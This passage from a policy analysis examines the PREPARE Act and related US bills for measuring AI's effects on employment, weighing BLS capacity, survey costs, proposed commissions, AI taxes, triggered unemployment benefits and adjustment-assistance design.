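Whether she is right depends on how much the department tries to do. On the timetable above, $18 million would pay for four yearly reports on 15 occupations, or $300,000 per occupation per report. That seems adequate, since it would cover a full-time analyst for each occupation and some data. Spread over all 867 detailed occupations, it would be about $5,200 per occupation per report, too little to study any of them closely. At $300,000 per occupation per report, even 100 occupations would cost $120 million, although much of the work, such as estimating how fast AI will improve, would only need to be done once.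 The $18 million looks sufficient for the bill's minimum but not for the faster, more detailed projections Rogers wants from BLS.

### The condition of BLS

BLS collected less data for its inflation reports in 2025 because it was short of resources. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the agency's funding further, according to Fox Business' *Labor Department inspector general announces audit of BLS data collection challenges*. BLS is also switching its state JOLTS figures from monthly to annual release, Newsroom America (2026) reported from a Census Bureau notice in September. The Census Bureau offered a webinar on using its Quarterly Workforce Indicators to track state labor markets instead, but those indicators don't count job openings.

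Fewer people answer the surveys, too. Equitable Growth notes that the CPS response rate has fallen over the past decade. Roughly nine in ten households responded in 2013, and about two in three do now. With the same sample of 60,000 households, that drop means about a quarter fewer interviews and makes chance errors about 16 percent larger. The greater danger is that people who stop answering differ from those who continue. For instance, they may have just lost a job and moved. BLS expects to publish a new study of bias from missing responses by the end of 2026, according to Legis1.

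Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist of the Labor Department who now heads the Economic Policy Institute, said the next commissioner would inherit a bureau "knee-capped by these cuts", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. She worried more about withheld resources and the president's attacks on the bureau than about tampering with the figures, which she thought whistleblowers would expose. Denice Ross, the government's chief data scientist under President Biden, had a similar concern about federal data generally. Dozens of datasets have vanished under Trump, but she said in FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026) that the loss of capacity might be the hardest damage to repair.

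Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025 after a weak jobs report with unusually large downward revisions, accusing her without evidence of rigging the numbers. He first chose the economist E.J. Antoni to replace her but withdrew the nomination. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. Matsumoto took over four days later, according to BLS's *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*, after the agency had gone a year without a confirmed head.

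Matsumoto is an inflation specialist who joined BLS in 2015 and was working at the White House when Trump picked him. At his confirmation hearing, he said he did not believe anyone had fabricated the bureau's data, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

The administration says BLS damaged its own reputation. Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trust it. He blamed a large downward revision to job growth under Biden, which was published after the 2024 election, and promised to be more open about how BLS makes revisions. House Republicans had made the same complaint a year earlier. When Democrats asked for a hearing on McEntarfer's dismissal, a committee spokesperson replied that BLS had "a long history of botching the release of jobs numbers", according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP mocks House Democrats’ request for a hearing*.

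The administration is right that the problems began before its cuts, since response rates had been falling for years. But large revisions come mostly from late or missing responses, and BLS needs staff and money to follow up on those. A commissioner who has seen a predecessor fired over a revision also has reason to fear the next one, even if the staff are honest.

Sonderling's other remedy is company data, which he says would supplement official statistics. Company data can't replace those statistics, because researchers need official surveys to find out who is missing from the company data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to tell that the gap for young workers was much larger among ADP's customers than in the country as a whole.

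On 13 August 2026, Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked its chairman, Tim Walberg, to hold a hearing in September on funding cuts and staff losses at three statistical agencies, including BLS. Scott wrote that another of the three, the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service, had lost roughly a third of its staff since fiscal year 2024 (*Scott letter to Chairman Tim Walberg re hearing on federal statistical agencies*, 2026). That agency has no role in the PREPARE Act, but its losses show how much a statistical agency can shrink in two years.

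### Can the agencies add questions for free?

The agencies are already adding a few AI questions to their surveys without the bill. The Census Bureau has twice added a temporary set of AI questions to the BTOS, and BLS plans to include some in the American Time Use Survey from January. Each extra question still takes respondents' time and costs money.

Asking the three monthly CPS questions that the Foundation for American Innovation drafted would cost about $400,000 a year in interviewing time. This assumes that each question takes 15 seconds, that interviewers ask them about all of the roughly 54,000 workers in the responding households, and that the resulting 675 or so hours of interviews a month cost $50 an hour. BLS would also have to pay for writing and testing the questions and processing the answers, but it could probably cover all of this without dropping anything.

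It could also ask only a quarter of the sample each month. With about 13,500 workers, the estimated share using AI on the job would still have a typical chance error of only about half a percentage point. Figures for small groups, such as young programmers, would be useless, but even the full sample is too small to provide those.

The responses lost to longer interviews might matter more than the extra wages. If the extra minute made even one household in 100 give up, the CPS would lose about 400 households' answers a month, including those about unemployment. The Census Bureau could test this by giving the new questions to a random part of the sample and comparing how many people in each group stayed in the survey the following month.

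A full annual supplement is harder to fit in. The agencies that want a CPS supplement usually pay for it, and section 203 doesn't specify who would pay for this one. Employers have to look up information to answer the Annual Business Survey and the Occupational Requirements Survey, so detailed questions about skills and training would be a real burden on them. If budgets stayed flat, the agencies would probably have to shorten other sections, rotate topics from year to year, or meet the requirement with a few shallow questions about AI.

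Congress could avoid the worst of these choices for about $1.6 million, which would cover four years of interview time for the three CPS questions. The bill sets aside more than that for comments and workshops.

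## What else has been proposed, and should Congress wait for data?

Since the spring of 2025, members of Congress have introduced about a dozen other bills that respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy. Most would collect data, support training or set up a commission, and a few would tax AI companies. Congress could improve help for everyone who loses a job without waiting for better data, but it needs that data for taxes or benefits that depend on whether AI caused the job losses. Even if the PREPARE Act passed in January 2027, its first results might not arrive until 2028.

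### The other data bills

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, identifies six bills from the year to 15 March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labor market, including the PREPARE Act. The bills focus mainly on measurement and training. GovAI warns that agencies may not be able to tell reliably which layoffs AI caused, and that training pilots, grants and tax credits may expand too slowly if AI changes jobs faster than earlier technologies did.

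Two of the six are training bills, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the AI Workforce Training Act. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* describes a tax incentive for employers to retrain workers, which is presumably the second bill. Mark Warner and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in December 2025. The table shows the other four, along with three newer data bills.

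| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | Add survey questions, layoff statements and forecasts | Banks, Hassan, Hickenlooper, Husted, Marshall | Senate HELP Committee |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Require quarterly company reports on jobs lost and gained because of AI | Hawley, Warner | Senate HELP Committee; House version introduced June 2026 |
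| Workforce of the Future Act | Have three departments study AI's effects and the skills workers need | Blunt Rochester, Hirono, Schiff | Introduced 2025 |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046, H.R. 8345) | Set up a commission to recommend laws | Warner, Rounds; in the House, Obernolte, Jacobs | Senate Commerce Committee; several House committees |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Collect voluntary company reports | Warner | Introduced spring 2026 |
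| AI DATA Act | Write three BLS surveys into law and add AI questions to the BTOS | Kelly, Banks, Young | Introduced June 2026 |
| RESULTS Act (S. 5157) | Pay states to link education and job records | Blunt Rochester, Marshall | Introduced July 2026 |

Most of these bills have sponsors from both parties, but the Workforce of the Future Act came from three Senate Democrats, as FedScoop reported. Several senators support more than one bill, so they probably don't see the bills as competing. All the bills have the same 3 January deadline.

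The AI DATA Act would fix a weakness in the PREPARE Act, which sets no schedule for its survey questions, by putting AI questions in the BTOS every quarter. It would also have the Labor and Commerce departments publish a yearly report combining data from BLS, the Census Bureau and other agencies, according to Sen. Mark Kelly. His *AI DATA One Pager* (2026) says the bill would authorize JOLTS, the time use survey and the longitudinal surveys by name. That might make it harder for an agency short of money to drop them.

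Warner's Workforce Transparency Act is a milder alternative to the mandatory reports that he and Hawley proposed. Companies could choose whether to report, and agencies could not hold it against them if they declined, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. The Labor Secretary could sue a participant that knowingly misrepresented its data. Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would also bar companies from submitting information that identifies individuals. The bill would probably have the same problem as the PREPARE Act's voluntary program, because companies that had used AI to cut staff could stay out. Unlike the PREPARE Act, it would set up a working group on data about early-career workers.

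### A commission with subpoenas

The Economy of the Future Commission would recommend laws to Congress. Under the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint three members, and the two minority leaders would each appoint two. Each leader would pick one member of Congress and fill the remaining places with outside experts on AI, education, retraining or taxation. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would be nonvoting members.

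The commission could subpoena testimony and documents if its two co-chairs, one from each party, signed the order. The PREPARE Act grants no power as strong. The commission could, for example, demand a bank's internal plans for using AI and see how many vacancies the bank had decided not to fill. That would reveal more about the bank's motives than any survey, though Congress could learn little about the whole economy from a few such cases.

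The proposed AI commission would have to deliver an interim report on AI's expected effects on jobs in seven months and a final report with recommendations in 13, according to MeriTalk's *House companion proposal aims to launch commission to study AI US jobs*. That is a short time, since the commission would also have to cover self-driving vehicles, robots in government and the energy that data centers use. BillSponsor, a bill-tracking site, puts the budget at $5.25 million.

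Two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, launched a private commission on AI and work on 11 June 2026, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). The commission plans to publish analyses and recommendations as AI's effects become clearer, but it can't compel companies to provide anything.

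### Linking state records

The RESULTS Act would do more than the PREPARE Act to show what happens to new graduates. It would rewrite a federal grant program for state data systems that connect records from schools, colleges, training programs and unemployment insurance. With a complete system, a state could see how many of its 2026 accounting graduates had a payroll job a year later, and compare them with the class of 2022. If its wage records also included occupations, it could distinguish graduates working as accountants from those working as receptionists at accounting firms.

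In *Senator Marshall Introduces Bill to Modernize Workforce Data*, Sen. Roger Marshall said, "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." But his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Reimagining Education and Skills through Unified Longitudinal Talent Systems (RESULTS) Act* (2026), would not require states to collect data on occupations. Each state that won a grant would have to carry out at least one of ten kinds of activity, one of which includes the option of adding job titles or occupation codes to unemployment insurance records. A state could choose to pay for a privacy officer or a public dashboard instead.

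The grants would be competitive and last up to four years. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary," so Congress would decide later how much to spend. If the sponsors mainly want to know how AI is changing occupations, they could require states to collect occupation codes as a condition of the grants, or at least give priority to states that agree to do so.

A state's own wage records also don't show the jobs of graduates who move away. Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's *RESULTS Act* (2026) would let states spend grants on multistate data projects and would give them better access to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of jobs and wages. The bill describes this access as a way to produce performance reports that the law already requires. A state could find out whether people who trained in Kansas got jobs in Missouri, but an economist studying AI would not get the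 same access.

States can collect better data without waiting for Congress. About half already collect some extra information, such as occupation or hours, in their wage records, though they do so unevenly, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model law for state legislatures. The institute is close to the Trump administration, but the more centrist Niskanen Center also supports collecting this information, in *The case for enhanced wage records*.

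### The case for measuring first

People who want Congress to wait for data worry that it will otherwise spend money on the wrong problem. If high interest rates are the main reason that graduates can't find office jobs, a tax on AI won't bring the jobs back and may discourage useful tools. If AI is the main reason, lower interest rates may not help much, and a grant to train more claims adjusters could prepare people for jobs that are about to disappear.

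At the July hearing, Palagashvili said that measurement should be "resilient across several possible futures," according to Sen. Jim Banks (2026). This is good advice for designing surveys, since one that asks only about layoffs would miss a hiring slowdown. It is a weaker reason to do what Mackenzie suggested in April and postpone other laws until the data improve. Congress would be deciding without data even if it did nothing, and it regularly legislates on things it can't measure well.

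### The case for helping workers now

Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act is the most detailed proposal to help workers without waiting for better data. Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it on 24 September 2026 with no co-sponsors. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into a fund for worker programs. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.

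Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous pay for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks. The fund would also support small businesses and paid service jobs that lead to careers depending on human judgment, trust or physical presence.

Supporters argue that laws usually arrive too late. In Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, the White House's chief digital officer under President Obama, said he had watched policy on internet platforms "arrive years after the consequences did." Erika McEntarfer, whom Trump fired as head of BLS, welcomed the bill's help for beginners and for people who lose their jobs mid-career. Kelly doesn't seem to think Congress has to choose between collecting better data and acting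 now, since he had introduced the AI DATA Act with Banks three months earlier.

Some groups outside Congress agree with him. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) says uncertainty about job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends monitoring AI's effects while preparing for rapid change. In May, a task force of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition from China, wrote in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) that "we do not have the luxury of waiting for certainty."

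The strongest argument for higher unemployment benefits is that nobody would have to establish why a job disappeared. A laid-off claims clerk would get the same amount whether the insurer had installed AI or lost customers. If AI eliminated few jobs, the government would spend little on people AI had displaced, but it would still pay higher benefits to everyone else who lost a job. The policy would therefore need to be worth its cost even if AI's effect turned out to be small.

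Higher benefits would do nothing for most people looking for a first job, because unemployment insurance depends on past earnings. The evidence of harm from AI is strongest for this group. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argued that the paid service jobs could give beginners the experience and judgment that firms want. How much the jobs would help depends on whether employers value that experience, which a small pilot could test.

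Kelly's tax on AI use shows how a law that targets AI itself can go wrong. It would price "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes, which the tax columnist Andrew Leahey criticized as odd (Leahey 2026). Ten kilobytes is about 10,000 characters of text. If the tax counts only what the AI produces, a system that decided 1,000 insurance claims with the word "approve" or "deny" would use less than one unit, while a single two-megabyte picture that might have replaced nobody would use 200. The tax could still raise money for workers, but it would be a poor way to make companies pay for the jobs they eliminate. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of how much the three taxes would raise.

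### Laws that wait for a trigger

Congress can also pass a law now that takes effect only if the job market gets worse. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with a usual maximum of 26 now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards.

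An automatic trigger avoids a long debate in the middle of a crisis, and the government already measures the unemployment rate. But 8.5 percent is a high threshold. The labor force has about 170 million people, so if unemployment started at 4.5 percent, AI could put nearly seven million more out of work before the full 52 weeks became available. People who stay in college or give up looking for work would not count toward the trigger.

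Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The tax would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). This condition is harder to write than Wyden's because someone has to decide whether AI caused the unemployment.

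Congress could use a trigger closer to the problem, such as a large fall in hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators already measure this, but the data come out months late. An ordinary recession could also set off this trigger, but people who can't find a first job in a recession need help too.

### Would data lead to rules?

Some conservatives and employers worry instead that Congress will do too much. Ford Copple of the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, sent the July hearing a statement about how AI already helps workers. He argued against harmful regulation, not data collection, saying that safeguards are not "pro-human" if they eliminate AI's benefits to people (Copple 2026, *Ford Copple Statement for the Record to the U.S. Senate HELP Subcommittee*).

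Still, reporting requirements can grow. In about a year, New York went from one question on its layoff form to a bill that would require yearly AI reports. Two U.S. House members, one from each party, have drafted a 269-page AI bill that would affect how employers manage layoffs and how closely the government monitors AI's effects on jobs, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, advice to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company might reasonably expect someone to propose taxing AI layoffs once the government counts them.

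Answers to Census Bureau surveys are confidential, and the PREPARE Act would bar regulators from using the data that companies share voluntarily. The act has no similar protection for its layoff statements, which would name the company, so businesses have more reason to oppose those statements than the survey questions.

Lawmakers haven't waited for better data to propose taxes and rules, either. Kelly and Casar wrote their bills without it. In June, Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed giving the government a 50 percent stake in large AI companies. If AI turns out to have little effect on employment, good statistics would be businesses' best argument against such bills.

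### How long would Congress have to wait?

The table uses the deadlines in the copy of the bill on AGORA. It assumes that the PREPARE Act became law at the start of January 2027, which is now very unlikely, and that agencies finished each task on its deadline. The dates for survey results are estimates because the bill sets no deadline for publishing them. The date for forecast scores is also an estimate because they would be due within 120 days after the official employment figures come out.

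| Date | What would appear |
|---|---|
| August 2027 | Report on the first expert workshop, and the lists of at least 15 occupations to study |
| October 2027 | Guidance for employers on layoffs involving AI |
| January 2028 | New questions in the five surveys, and the first layoff statements |
| Early 2028 | First BTOS answers to the new questions |
| February 2028 | First employment forecasts |
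| July 2028 | First figures on moves between occupations, or a report on why the Census Bureau can't produce them |
| January 2029 | Study of rapid help for workers, and a report on companies' voluntary data |
| Late 2029 | First answers from the Annual Business Survey |
| Late 2030 | First scores for the two-year forecasts |

The agencies could move faster, as BLS is trying to do with its time use survey. But one round of answers shows only conditions at the time. To measure change, researchers would need a second round or a way to link the answers to records of firms' earlier hiring. The bill doesn't require the Census Bureau to link the first BTOS answers to payroll records. If the bureau did so anyway, the results might come out in late 2028, when someone who graduated at 22 in the spring of 2026 would be 24 or 25.

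The commission would also have to base its recommendations mostly on the evidence that exists today. If its bill passed on the same day as the PREPARE Act, its final report would be due in February 2028, just as the first new data were appearing.

Conclusive data therefore won't arrive until at least 2029, and probably later if the next Congress has to start over. That would be a long time to delay higher unemployment benefits or more service jobs, whose value doesn't depend much on the new data. It may be worth waiting before taxing AI use, because a badly designed tax could do lasting damage and nobody yet knows how to connect such a tax to lost jobs.

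Acting before the data arrives would also take time. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's pay. If lawmakers want states to replace 75 percent of pay in a future crisis, states will have to prepare before it begins.

### Planning help before it is needed

Section 402 of the PREPARE Act would begin that kind of planning. Within a year of enactment, the Labor Secretary would have to arrange a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" for people who lose jobs or can't find them because of AI. The study could cost up to $1 million and would have to be public within two years. It would cover what help to offer, what a program would cost, and how to decide quickly who qualifies, but Congress would have to pass another law to provide the help.

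The study would have to consider the lessons of trade adjustment assistance, a program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. The bill doesn't say what those lessons are, but deciding who qualified was clearly a problem. A group of workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had "contributed importantly" to their job losses. The department stopped approving new groups in July 2022, when its authority lapsed.

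Petitions suited a factory that closed because of imports, but they would suit AI much less well because firms often use it to avoid hiring. If a call center uses AI instead of advertising fifteen vacancies, there is no group of former coworkers who could petition together. Even after a layoff, investigators would find it as hard as employers do to separate AI's effect from that of lost customers.

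Section 402 therefore includes the question of whether the department could give preliminary approval and check the details later. Suppose 1,000 claims clerks lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI, and help costs $10,000 each. If strict rules let only 180 of the 300 prove their case, the program costs $1.8 million and leaves out 120 people it was meant for. If every laid-off claims clerk qualifies, it costs $10 million and reaches all 300, along with 700 who lost their jobs for other reasons. Those 700 also need work, so most of the extra money isn't wasted, but it is then hard to justify giving less help to a laid-off cook who needs work too.

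Trade assistance also shows why a new program should include a good test of whether it works. An official evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were earning less four years later. In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. He found that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain faded by the end. Hyman's method is more convincing because chance largely determined which investigator handled a petition. Section 402 includes the question of whether pilot programs could assign help at random, which would be an even better test.

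Heck suggested a different way to think about who needs help, based on "adaptive capacity," or how well a worker can cope with losing a job. He raised the idea when Blunt Rochester asked him about women and people of color, according to Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on How to Protect American Workers* (2026). Workers cope better if they have skills that transfer easily and enough savings for a long search. He said that women hold 93 percent of jobs as secretaries and administrative assistants, and that nearly half of customer service representatives are workers of color.

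In a program based on this idea, caseworkers would assess what a person needs to find another job, which they can do now, instead of whether the person lost the last one to AI. The Labor Department already funds research on training and could try such a program in a few cities without waiting for the PREPARE Act.
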